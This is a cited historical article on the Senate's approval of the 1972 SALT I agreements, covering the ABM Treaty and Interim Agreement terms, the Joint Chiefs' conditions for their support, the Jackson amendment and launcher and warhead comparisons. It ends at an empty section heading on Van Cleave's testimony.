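# Senate approval of the 1972 SALT I agreements and the Jackson amendment on equal limits

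## What did the 1972 agreements limit, and why did Congress have a say?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements on nuclear weapons in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze each country's number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with more. Congress approved both agreements by wide margins within about four months. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the American armed services, asked for new weapons programmes in return for their support, and Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union.

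### The weapons

Strategic forces are nuclear weapons that can strike the other superpower's homeland from long range. Both countries had land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. The negotiators counted a land-based missile as an ICBM if it could fly further than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The Interim Agreement counted launchers, which are the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles, rather than missiles or warheads. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and similar means, and a satellite can find a silo far more easily than it can count the warheads inside.

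Launcher counts are therefore an incomplete measure of each side's missile strength. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) are several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, but a silo counts as one launcher whether its missile carries one warhead or three. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver, which limits how many warheads it can carry and how large they can be. In 1972 the United States led in MIRVs and the Soviet Union led in throw-weight.

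### Why both governments wanted limits

Each government wanted to stop something the other was building. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (Garrity and Mahan), which draws on the White House tapes, the Soviet Union was quickly adding ICBMs and submarine launchers, including very large "heavy" ICBMs that might threaten American missiles even in hardened silos. The United States had essentially stopped adding missiles, submarines and bombers and was fitting MIRVs instead. Congress, in the middle of the Vietnam War, was reluctant to support more. "We can't build and they know it," President Nixon told his National Security Council in March 1972, according to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013), the Joint Chiefs' official history. The Soviets wanted limits on missile defence. They had a small system around Moscow, while plans for the American system, Safeguard,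 called for as many as twelve complexes. A country that expects to lose some of its missiles to a defence has a reason to build more. In December 1970 Moscow proposed an agreement on defences alone, which would have let it continue its own missile programme. Nixon refused to separate the two, because Safeguard was what he had to trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up.

Most of the government did not see the bargain take shape. Richard Nixon, a Republican who regarded foreign policy as his personal strength, left much of it to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who dealt privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, did not know in early 1971 that this channel existed. Neither did the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, a former congressman with long experience of military budgets. Admiral Thomas Moorer chaired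 the Joint Chiefs. In the Senate, J. William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, which heard testimony on the agreements. Jackson, a hawkish Democrat from Washington State, favoured military strength over concessions to a rival. He had fought for the ABM programme and said he had serious misgivings about the Interim Agreement.

### The ABM Treaty

The State Department (1972) explained the terms to Nixon in a letter of 10 June. Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of ICBM silos. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres, and their centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Neither area could hold more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming ones. Each side could therefore have at most 200 interceptors against an opponent with more than a thousand ICBMs. Nobody could expect such a defence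 to stop a full attack, so it gave the other side little reason to build more missiles.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Soviet Union kept its missile defence system around Moscow. The United States kept the complex it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had to give up another it had started near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty also restricted radars, because a country could build a network of large radars first and then quickly add the interceptors.

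Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. On 9 May, Smith had told the Soviets that if the two governments did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years, American supreme interests could be jeopardised, which would give Washington grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The statement was unilateral, but Smith promised that the administration would inform Congress of it, and the State Department repeated it in full in its June letter.

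### The Interim Agreement

The signed text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but let them finish those already under construction. It gives no ICBM totals. The familiar figures of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers come from the State Department's letter, and the Soviet figure is an American estimate of launchers in service or under active construction on the day of signature. The submarine numbers are in a protocol to the agreement.

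| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at signature | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers allowed without replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on SLBM launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The United States could go above 656 submarine missile tubes, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by retiring an older launcher for each new tube. The retired launcher could be an ICBM launcher of a type dating from before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. Dismantling had to begin by the time the new submarine started sea trials.

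The limits held each side's total constant while letting it move launchers from land to sea. The Soviet Union began with 1,618 ICBM launchers and 740 SLBM launchers, a total of 2,358. If it replaced 210 old ICBM launchers with the 210 extra submarine tubes it was allowed, it would have 1,408 and 950, the same total. The United States could likewise replace its 54 ageing Titan II ICBMs with 54 extra tubes, keeping its total at 1,710. Jackson and his allies attacked the Soviet lead of 648 launchers, a count that leaves out bombers and MIRVs.

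The agreement also did not count old missiles on Soviet diesel submarines towards the 950, though it counted modern missiles on any submarine. It did not ban mobile ICBMs. The American delegation dropped its demand for a ban on 20 May and said instead that the United States would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Both sides could modernise their existing missiles and launchers. The State Department pointed out that the United States could go on converting silos for Minuteman III and submarine tubes for Poseidon, the two American missiles with MIRVs.

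The closest the agreements came to limiting throw-weight was a ban on converting silos for light or older ICBMs into silos for modern heavy ones. The delegations also agreed that no silo would grow by more than 10 to 15 percent. They never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile, so the Americans announced their own definition (anything significantly larger in volume than the largest light ICBM then in service) and said they expected the Soviets to take due account of it. This was a weak substitute for an agreed definition.

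The agreement would expire after five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner. Its terms were not to prejudice those of the next agreement, so formally its unequal limits set no precedent.

### Treaty or joint resolution

Like any treaty, the ABM Treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the House of Representatives had no vote on it. American law also recognises executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without that two-thirds vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) lists three kinds: those that Congress authorises or approves, those that rest on an existing treaty, and those that a president makes on his own authority. The Interim Agreement went to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which passes each house by simple majority and then goes to the president to sign. The State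 Department justified the difference by the agreement's narrow scope and short life, since it was meant to restrain offensive arms only until the two governments could negotiate a treaty on them.

According to Poole, the Interim Agreement "did not need congressional assent" but Nixon decided to seek it anyway. Nixon's own words at the signing ceremony also make the vote sound like a courtesy. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, Nixon (1972) spoke of an executive agreement and a "cooperative venture" with Congress.

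Poole is right that the agreement did not need two-thirds of the Senate, but his broader claim conflicts with section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. The wording in force in 1972 appears in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), a Justice Department memorandum of 12 June for Nixon's counsel. Section 33 barred any action "under this or any other law" that would "obligate the United States to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its armed forces or armaments. The only exceptions were for action "pursuant to the treaty making power of the President under the Constitution" or "authorized by further affirmative legislation by the Congress of the United States". A promise not to build ICBM silos for five years is an obligation to limit armaments on any ordinary reading, so Nixon needed a treaty or a statute.

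A president could argue around this by claiming to act under the Constitution alone, and so not "under this or any other law". He could also rely on the phrase about treaty-making power, as the Justice Department did in June. Its lawyers reasoned that the president holds part of this power alone, since he negotiates treaties, and that it covers steps toward a treaty and even temporary substitutes for one, which the Interim Agreement arguably was.

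But the Justice Department was defending only the standstill, an understanding that both governments would observe the limits from the day of signature while Congress considered them. Even then, its lawyers conceded that someone could make a technical argument that section 33 barred the standstill, and their answer relied on Nixon's request for congressional approval. They also said section 33 was meant to stop a president from making arms limitation agreements on his own. A five-year freeze without a vote would have been such an agreement. If calling an agreement "interim" were enough to avoid section 33, the section would restrict very little.

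The sounder reading is that the law required Congress's approval, so Nixon had to choose between a treaty and a statute. The title of Public Law 92-448 (U.S. Congress, 1972) fits this reading because it gives "approval and authorization" for the president to accept the agreement, wording close to that of section 33. Nixon asked for approval, so nobody had to settle the question. Congress loosened the rule in 1994, and the version now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title applies only to limits on American forces "in a militarily significant manner". A freeze on all new ICBM silos would surely have met that test.

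The Senate could also block the Interim Agreement by rejecting the ABM Treaty, because the agreement could enter into force only together with the treaty. A third of the senators plus one could have stopped both, but opponents came nowhere near that number. The joint resolution was more useful to critics because it was ordinary legislation, which a senator could amend on the floor with a simple majority, as Jackson did.

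The main dates, all in 1972:

- **26 May:** Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sign both agreements in Moscow, and the standstill begins.
- **2 June:** The Joint Chiefs send Laird the three assurances they want in return for their endorsement.
- **10 June:** The State Department recommends that Nixon send the treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses.
- **3 August:** The Senate consents to the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.
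- **By late September:** Both houses pass the joint resolution, with Jackson's amendment in it.
- **30 September:** Nixon signs the joint resolution and ratifies the ABM Treaty.
- **3 October:** The two governments exchange the final documents, and both agreements enter into force.

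## What did the Joint Chiefs ask for in return for their support?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff put their conditions in writing on 2 June 1972, a week after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreements. They had lost most of their arguments about the numbers, and had won neither the equal totals nor the maximum term of thirty months that they wanted. So they asked for weapons and intelligence programmes that would make the terms tolerable. Poole traces the months of meetings and telephone calls that led to this request, relying heavily on the diary that Moorer dictated every day.

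### From a freeze to equal aggregates

In the summer of 1971 the Chiefs still accepted a freeze. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)*, Moorer (1971) recommended to Laird that each side freeze its ICBMs and SLBMs at the number in operation on 8 July, or by the end of the year at the latest. Each side could have the same number of heavy missiles, although the United States had none. Both agreements would lapse after two years unless the governments had negotiated a fuller one. In the last paragraph of the long memorandum, Moorer asked that the agreements run alongside "an active program of hedges designed to avoid a deterioration of US security", a request that anticipated the assurances of 1972.

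The later the freeze's cut-off date, the more silos and submarines the Soviet Union could finish and keep, and the date kept slipping while Soviet construction continued. On 31 July 1971 the Chiefs calculated that with a cut-off at the end of December the Soviet Union would have between 1,572 and 1,592 ICBM launchers and between 720 and 736 SLBM launchers, a combined lead of roughly 600 over the United States. They warned Laird that the United States would be "frozen in a position of serious strategic inferiority".

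On 1 November the Chiefs gave up on the freeze, telling Laird that the scale of Soviet construction had made it militarily unsound. General Allison, their representative on the American delegation, wanted to hold firm on it. The Chiefs cited recent war games in which the damage consistently favoured the Soviet side. They proposed equal aggregates instead, with each country having a total of 2,375 strategic weapons, and later specified that each side should be free to choose its own mix. The figure was the American estimate of what the Soviet Union would have once it finished everything then under construction. Poole calls the proposal a milestone in the talks.

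The Chiefs conceded that the United States might never build up to 2,375, and that new technology might make it unnecessary, but they wanted the right to do so. Equal aggregates were therefore a rather weak form of arms control. The Soviet Union would not have had to stop anything it had started, and the United States would have gained permission to add weapons that Congress showed little sign of funding. Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, sent the proposal to the White House, commenting that the Chiefs' terms were more favourable to the United States than his own but less negotiable. On 15 November Nixon instructed the delegation to keep pursuing a freeze.

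Moorer came close to accepting this criticism. In WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations*, an interview from the mid-1980s, he called Jackson's demand for equality a good idea but said nobody could have made a case for it in 1972, because the Soviets were already ahead and the American production lines had stopped. He also recalled taking the position "at the outset" that the two sides should have equal aggregates. But his memorandum of June 1971 would have frozen each side at its own total, which suggests that he remembered his position as more consistent than it was.

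### Conditions before the summit

The Chiefs tried again on 6 March 1972. They asked for equal aggregates with freedom to mix, an equal limit on heavy missiles, and no agreement unless it covered submarine missiles. They also warned that accepting an unfavourable balance in an interim agreement could set a poor precedent for the permanent one. They argued that inferiority had political and psychological effects, even if some thought the numbers militarily trivial. The signed agreement included a clause that its interim terms would not prejudice those of the next agreement, which addressed the worry about precedent on paper.

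Three days later Laird discussed the Chiefs' position with Kissinger, who told him that "if Moorer can't line up the Chiefs, then maybe we shouldn't reappoint him." Moorer had been chairman since July 1970 and was up for reappointment that summer. Kissinger evidently saw securing the Chiefs' support as part of the chairman's job.

Moorer still pressed his case, debating submarine missiles with Kissinger at three meetings of the Verification Panel, where the agencies worked out their positions on SALT. He expected the Soviet Union to finish 70 or more modern missile submarines before the first Trident, the planned successor to existing American missile submarines, went to sea. Kissinger pointed out that the same would happen with no agreement. Moorer answered that no agreement was still better than one that froze only ICBMs, because the next round of talks would suffer. After signing an ABM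 treaty, he said, "we will have used our only pressure for offensive limitations". His point about bargaining was reasonable, though it depended on Congress continuing to fund the missile defences. Kissinger also did not see what a freeze of 24 or 30 months would achieve, since the Soviets could keep their production lines ready and speed up when it ended.

Nixon's instructions of 23 March were a compromise. He directed the delegation to press for including submarine missiles, as the Chiefs wanted, but the offensive agreement would last five years.

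In Moscow in April, Brezhnev offered Kissinger a limit of 950 Soviet submarine launchers against 800 for the United States and its NATO allies. When Nixon put this to his advisers on 1 May, Laird endorsed it. Moorer said the Chiefs opposed any agreement that would leave the United States permanently inferior. Over the next five years the Soviet Union could add a great deal to its arsenal, while the United States would add no new weapon systems. The Chiefs would therefore support Brezhnev's numbers only if the government accelerated Trident immediately. Moorer said they would justify their support by arguing that American bombers, technology and MIRVs would offset the Soviet lead in launchers.

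The United States already had all of those advantages in November, when the Chiefs called a freeze unsound. The difference on 1 May was that a submarine deal was in sight and Moorer had said what he wanted in return for supporting it.

On 19 May, three days before the summit, Kissinger and Moorer briefed hawkish members of Congress who might oppose the agreements. Kissinger told them that the treaty allowed a defence of Washington because the Chiefs had insisted on it. Moorer noted afterwards that this was incomplete, because the Chiefs had chosen Washington and Grand Forks only when the alternative was Grand Forks and Malmstrom, and had wanted all three. Jackson, who was there, recalled arguing for the ABM programme on the grounds that fewer than two sites protecting ICBMs made no military sense, and Moorer privately agreed. Moorer told the members that the country still had an adequate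 deterrent and was not inferior. But he said that unless Congress funded Trident and the B-1, a new heavy bomber, "we could not live with this proposed agreement."

The next day Nixon dictated instructions for Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, who was staying in Washington. In the White House's *Memorandum for Al Haig* (1972), Nixon wrote of "avoiding a massive right-wing revolt on the SALT agreement". He wanted Haig, Moorer, Laird and Kenneth Rush, who had succeeded Packard, to approach conservative senators and opinion makers one by one before the announcement came from Moscow. The list included Jackson and the Republican senators Barry Goldwater and John Tower. The four men were to tell them that "the military totally supports what we are doing", and that the president was determined to go ahead as fast as possible with MIRVs, the B-1 and ULMS, the programme that became Trident.

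The first claim was an exaggeration. Moorer had told some of the same people a day earlier that his support depended on Congress, and five days later the Chiefs nearly refused their support.

### 25 May 1972

When the summit opened on 22 May, the two governments still had to agree how to count the Soviet Union's old missile submarines, the diesel-powered Golf class and the nuclear-powered Hotel class. If neither class counted, the Soviet Union could keep all of these boats in addition to the 62 modern submarines and 950 launchers in the agreement. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1972) told Smith on 21 May that "for Congressional reasons" the Soviets had to retire some of the old boats as they built up to 62 modern ones.

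Early in the afternoon of 24 May, Moorer told Haig that the Chiefs could not support leaving both classes out. The next day's exchanges follow, in Washington time, which was seven hours behind Moscow.

At 06:00 Haig telephoned with a message from Kissinger that the Soviets insisted on keeping 22 Golfs and 9 Hotels. Moorer, Rush and CIA director Richard Helms recommended delaying the agreement.

At about 13:00 Haig relayed a new Soviet offer. Poole writes that the Soviets would scrap the Golfs and keep the Hotels, but his figures suggest the reverse. Moorer and Rush rejected the offer because it would leave the Soviet Union with 84 boats and 1,020 launchers, 22 boats and 70 launchers over the limits. That excess matches the Golfs. There were 22 of them, and Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, counted 60 launchers on 20 diesel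 boats and 10 more on two test boats. The Soviets almost certainly offered to give up the Hotels and keep the Golfs, as in the final agreement.

Moorer thought the Soviets would give way if the Americans held firm. He wrote in his diary, "I do not believe that we can support before Congress" any proposal that allowed more than 950 missiles and 62 submarines. Laird, apparently suspecting a compromise, separately urged Nixon to insist on both limits.

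At 16:55 Smith sent his advice to Kissinger from Helsinki, where the formal delegations were meeting. He would hold the American position that night. If the whole agreement came to depend on the diesel boats, he could accept them, provided the Soviets kept no more than these boats, put no modern missiles on them and counted any modern replacements under the ceilings. Smith then had second thoughts and cabled again, warning against a "free ride" for the Soviets. Kissinger sent a sharp reply, which the State Department's editors print in a note to Smith's message. The dispute concerned 60 missiles, less than 3 percent of the Soviet force. They had a range of 300 to 700 miles, and the submarines carrying them had to surface to fire. Kissinger asked how the United States would be safer if the talks failed and it faced the Golfs, the Hotels and 240 other launchers that the Soviets would otherwise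 have to retire.

Kissinger's military argument was much stronger than the Chiefs'. They objected mainly for political reasons. The numbers 62 and 950 were simple to defend to senators, and an exception for old submarines would need explaining.

Haig then telephoned Moorer to report the "grievous distress" of Nixon and Kissinger over the Chiefs' opposition. Moorer arranged a conference call with the service chiefs and told them they could say no or say that a compromise was better than no treaty. General William Westmoreland of the Army said that, put that way, he could live with a compromise. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt of the Navy complained, with a crude comparison to rape, that the Chiefs were being asked for consent after being repeatedly overridden.

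At 18:54 Moorer gave Haig the Chiefs' agreed position. They still favoured 62 submarines and 950 missiles. But if the Soviet proposal was the best the president could get, "the JCS acquiesce provided we accelerate our on-going offensive programs" and improve existing systems. They also asked for an effort to count any newer missiles installed on Golf submarines within the 950, and to freeze the Golfs as they were.

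Haig answered by reading a message he had just received from Moscow. The president was "unwilling to see some 300-mile SLBMs stand in the way" of ceilings on Soviet missiles, and he expected senior officials to support the proposal fully. Haig suggested to Moorer that it would be better "if you could get a warmer endorsement".

At 20:47 Moorer called the service heads again. They considered "concur", "endorse" and "consent". Westmoreland preferred "accept", but Zumwalt and General John Ryan of the Air Force objected that it implied they could reject a decision by their commander in chief. Zumwalt then proposed "in accord", and everyone agreed. At 21:24, when it was past four in the morning in Moscow, Moorer read Haig the new statement. Nixon and Brezhnev signed late that day.

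The Chiefs had been careful for years about what they appeared to endorse. Freeman (1970) sent Laird a study of one possible SALT proposal and warned, in *Memorandum From the Vice Director of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Freeman)*, that considering the proposal did not mean the Chiefs endorsed it. The choice of verb also mattered to the White House, which needed a phrase it could repeat to senators, because "acquiesce" would have implied that the Chiefs had lost an argument.

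The Chiefs changed only two things between 18:54 and 21:24. They replaced "acquiesce" with "in accord", the warmer wording Nixon wanted, and dropped the last sentence, about newer missiles on the Golfs. They kept the proviso about accelerating offensive programmes, so their support was still conditional.

The sentence they dropped concerned a real problem. The signed agreement counted modern missiles on any submarine, but on 24 July Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a private clarification that defined "modern" by the type of missile deployed on recent nuclear submarines. In theory, the Soviets could then have put unlimited numbers of other new missiles on diesel boats. Zumwalt learned of the clarification in mid-1973, and the Chiefs pressed for a change. After Jackson made the clarification public in 1974, the two governments fixed the problem by counting every submarine missile flight-tested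 since 1965.

### The memorandum of 2 June

A week after the signing, the Chiefs sent Laird what Poole describes as their conditions for endorsing the outcome. They wanted three assurances, in the form of "a formalized national program" that the government would review every year:

1. a broad range of intelligence capabilities and operations to verify that the Soviet Union was complying;
2. aggressive programmes to improve and modernise American forces;
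3. vigorous research and development.

The Chiefs warned that concluding further negotiations on offensive weapons without these would endanger national security. They also wanted the country to be able to expand its strategic forces quickly if either agreement broke down or the talks collapsed. Soviet compliance would reduce the potential gap, but the American advantage could still disappear if the Soviet Union concentrated on MIRVs. That was a sensible concern, given the Soviet lead in throw-weight.

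The memorandum went on to particular programmes and policies.

| Subject | What it was | What the Chiefs asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Trident | A new missile submarine with longer-range missiles | Keep up the momentum |
| B-1 | A new heavy bomber | Keep up the momentum |
| Hard-site defence | Short-range radars and interceptors to protect ICBM silos | Keep up the momentum |
| Submarine-launched cruise missiles | Missiles that fly through the air like small unmanned aircraft | Speed up the early design work |
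| Defence of Washington | The ABM site that the treaty allowed around the capital | Take immediate steps toward deployment |
| Nuclear material | Material for new warheads | Make sure there would be enough |
| Comprehensive test ban | An agreement to end all nuclear tests | Oppose it |

The agreements did not prohibit most of these requests. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or cruise missiles, and it let both sides replace old submarines with new ones. The exception was hard-site defence, which the ABM Treaty allowed at only one field of silos. The Chiefs could reasonably want the research to continue, but the United States had just given up the right to deploy much of what it produced.

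The request about nuclear tests had the least to do with SALT. The Chiefs argued that the United States needed to keep testing to improve its forces, and that the Soviets needed tests less because they had more experience with atmospheric testing and a large advantage in throw-weight. Nobody was asking the Senate to approve a test ban in 1972, but the Chiefs were using their support for SALT to discourage one.

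By 2 June Nixon had already signed the agreements, so the Joint Chiefs could no longer change them. But Congress had not yet voted, and its committees would want to hear from the chiefs' chairman and the secretary of defense.

### What Congress heard

According to Poole, Moorer, the country's senior officer, repeated the position of 2 June in his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He supported the agreements and explained what the country had to do to make them safe. Moorer told WGBH that Laird fully supported the conditions before Congress.

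Opponents of SALT used this against the agreements. A 2022 critique published by the National Institute for Public Policy argues that Laird, the Chiefs and the delegation had all acknowledged that the agreements "in and of themselves are unsatisfactory unless certain future conditions are met". This is a fair inference from what the Chiefs wrote on 2 June. However, the critique overstates the delegation's position when it claims that the United States "would then have to withdraw" if the two sides reached no fuller agreement within five years. Smith's statement of 9 May gave Washington grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty but did not oblige it to.

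The Chiefs' conditions helped senators who distrusted the Soviet Union, because they could vote for both agreements and then cite Moorer when funding for Trident came up. The conditions created a problem for senators who liked the agreements but disliked the weapons, since voting against Trident or the B-1 now meant voting against the terms on which the Chiefs had supported arms control.

### Did the Chiefs have a veto?

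There is some evidence that the Joint Chiefs' support mattered, at least in practice. The ABM Treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and conservatives who might have accepted it from Nixon could have found it hard to accept if the Chiefs openly opposed it. Nixon's White House memorandum of 20 May shows how much he worried about this. He wrote that liberals would never support him, whereas "the hawks are our hard-core". On the night of 25 May, with the agreement nearly finished, his staff spent hours getting the Chiefs to improve one phrase.

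The Chiefs lost on almost every term they cared about. Nixon ignored equal aggregates in his November instructions and the thirty-month limit in his March instructions, and the Soviets kept their Golf-class submarines. Moorer's side did get submarine missiles included, which Laird also strongly favoured. The State Department's Office of the Historian, explaining its choice of archives for a volume on SALT, describes the Chiefs and three other agencies as "strong bureaucratic players" that "were not the key voices". On 25 May the Chiefs themselves would not use a word that implied they could refuse, which suggests they did not have a veto.

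The other reading is that the White House won the Chiefs' consent by promising programmes it already wanted. The dates support this reading for Trident and the B-1. In November 1971 Nixon ordered a study of how to improve American submarine missiles. In March he told the National Security Council that if the Soviets would not limit submarines, he could get Congress to fund an American programme. He promised to go ahead with ULMS and the B-1 at "the fastest pace possible" thirteen days before the Chiefs' memorandum. Kissinger, too, described the Interim Agreement as a way to slow the Soviets until the next generation of American weapons was under way. Moorer remembered Nixon agreeing to all of his conditions, which is plausible because the two men wanted much the same things.

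The Chiefs may have meant their conditions sincerely, since they had asked for hedges in June 1971, long before anyone needed to win support for a finished agreement. Even without a promise of Trident, they would have had reason enough to consent, if grudgingly. Allison thought the Interim Agreement was better than a Soviet build-up without limits, and he was probably right, since the United States was adding no launchers of its own.

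The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, but it leaves out Congress, which would have to fund the weapons. Nixon had defended the agreement to Haig by saying that "we simply can't get from the Congress the additional funds needed" to go on competing in missiles. The Chiefs' conditions gave him a new argument for money because they tied Trident and the B-1 to a popular agreement. He could promise freely because Congress had to provide the money, and the Chiefs were getting only a commitment to ask for the weapons.

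Moorer later told WGBH that "you never know how stable" an agreement with a politician is. He said he would not have supported the ABM Treaty if he had known that Congress would refuse to defend Washington, and he was still angry that President Jimmy Carter had cancelled the B-1.

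## Did the Interim Agreement leave the United States behind?

The Interim Agreement did leave the United States behind in launchers. The Soviet total of 2,358 was 648, or 38 percent, higher than the American total of 1,710. Both countries had the right to build more submarine tubes, but using it would not change the gap because each extra tube replaced an older launcher.

Adding each country's ceiling on submarine tubes to its ICBM launchers makes the Soviet lead look larger than it was. The totals are 2,568 for the Soviet Union (950 tubes and 1,618 launchers) and 1,764 for the United States (710 and 1,054), but neither country could legally have had that many. Adding the ceilings this way overcounts the Soviet force by 210 launchers and the American force by 54, which widens the gap from 648 to 804.

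Representative Thomas Morgan, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the House that to reach 950 tubes the Soviets would have to dismantle 210 ICBMs and some 30 missiles on about nine older nuclear submarines (*Congressional Record*, 18 August 1972). His figures are correct, although they add up to 240 retirements for 210 extra tubes. The 740 tubes already included the 30 old ones, so the Soviets could replace those without changing the number of tubes. The overall total of 2,358 excludes the 60 launchers on diesel-powered Golf submarines, which would bring it to 2,418.

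Other figures from 1972 do not match these. Soviet negotiators claimed 48 modern submarines with 768 missiles, and the Americans counted fewer, so the two sides settled on 740 missiles as a baseline. Estimates of the overall balance also differed. Hubert Humphrey, a former vice president who had returned to the Senate, compared projections in the *Monitor* with Admiral Moorer's testimony, according to the *Congressional Record* (1972) for 3 August. The newspaper's figures gave the United States a clear advantage for the next five years, while Moorer's showed a nearly even balance.

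### What the launcher count left out

The British physicist Frank Barnaby listed many of the missing weapons in a paper for a Carnegie Endowment conference in Geneva, included in *European Security, SALT and U.S.-European Relations* (Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues, 1972). Kissinger's staff made a similar comparison for the administration's own use in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which survive in a transcription on a private website. The two sources give different figures for bombers, so the table shows both.

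| Measure in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Did the Interim Agreement limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM and SLBM launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 | Yes |
| Heavy bombers | 450 to 457 | 140 to 190 | No |
| Strategic warheads | 5,700 | 2,500 | No |
| MIRVs | On Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles | No known test | No |
| Modern heavy ICBMs | None | 313 | Yes, it froze the number of launchers |
| Total explosive power of missiles | About one-third of the Soviet total | About three times the American total | No |
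| Nuclear forces near the other side | Aircraft in Europe and on carriers, submarine bases in Scotland and Spain | Medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States | No |
| Allies' missile submarines | Four British, and perhaps four French by 1976 | None | No |

Adding the bombers shrinks the Soviet lead from 648 to between 331 and 388. The agreement left bombers out mainly because the two governments could not agree on which aircraft were strategic. The Soviets wanted to count every American weapon that could reach their territory, including tactical aircraft in Europe, but not their own medium-range missiles, which threatened America's allies.

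The United States had fewer missiles than the Soviet Union but more than twice as many warheads, because it was already putting several on each missile. Kissinger's staff expected Minuteman III to raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100. The staff thought that if the Soviets deployed MIRVs widely, the United States could add nearly 1,000 more by converting the rest of the force, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines by accepting a shorter missile range.

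Submarine totals are also misleading, because a submarine in port or on a long journey to its patrol area poses no threat. Barnaby reported that, because of geography and the American bases in Scotland and Spain, the Soviet Union might need three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on station. At that rate, the 62 modern submarines the Soviets could have would match 41 American ones, which is how many the United States had. When the Soviets raised the imbalance, the Americans answered that the agreements already compensated for any advantage from the bases. In saying so, they came close to admitting that some of the extra Soviet submarines were there to make up for geography.

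The Soviets wanted compensation for British and French submarines too. They accepted that the United States and its NATO allies would have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers, but claimed the right to build more if the allies exceeded those numbers. The United States rejected the claim, which had little practical importance because 41 American, four British and four French submarines would total only 49.

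Throw-weight was the measure that most worried Jackson, but the 1972 sources more often compare explosive power, which is an imperfect substitute. According to Barnaby, the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, probably carried either one warhead of 20 to 25 megatons or three of five megatons, whereas a Minuteman warhead was below two megatons. A single enormous warhead is an inefficient way to attack a silo, but a missile that can lift one can instead carry many smaller warheads once its owner has learned to aim them separately. The Soviet advantage in throw-weight was therefore partly the potential to deploy more warheads later.

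### The administration's case

On 15 June, Nixon and Kissinger briefed members of five congressional committees. In remarks quoted in the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), Nixon said he was not asking Congress to take his decision "on blind faith" and told the members to put their questions to Kissinger.

In their notes, Kissinger's staff predicted that critics would call the agreement a ratification of Soviet superiority, because the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missiles. They answered by comparing the agreement with what would happen without one, rather than with an ideal agreement. The United States had no plans to build more ICBM launchers, and even a rushed programme could not deliver a new submarine before 1978. The Soviets were building eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to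 85 modern ones by 1977. The United States was therefore stopping some Soviet programmes without giving up any offensive programme of its own.

Cabinet officers and negotiators made the same case in the hearings. Laird told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we have applied brakes to the momentum" of Soviet missile deployments, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a hostile conservative review that collects the main claims of 1972. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, thought the limit on numbers would probably slow Soviet progress, because any further advance would have to wait for better technology. Secretary of State William Rogers cited the statement of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow as a sign that both sides meant to carry out the agreements in good faith. Kissinger argued that a country that got around the agreement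 would endanger its whole relationship with the other side.

The United States was adding no launchers, but the freeze could have stopped a Soviet build-up only if the Soviets were planning one. Kissinger's staff were less sure of this in private. "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers," they wrote about ICBMs. If so, the freeze had not prevented an ICBM build-up and was only insurance against one. Barnaby, who had no reason to help Jackson, also thought the Soviet ICBM programme was already coming to a halt and that only submarine construction was going at full speed.

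The administration did not want the Senate to attach reservations to the treaty. Before he testified, Rogers told Nixon and Kissinger that they should oppose any reservations "like hell", according to a conversation published by the Office of the Historian. Kissinger agreed that every reservation would require a new negotiation.

### Van Cleave's testimony

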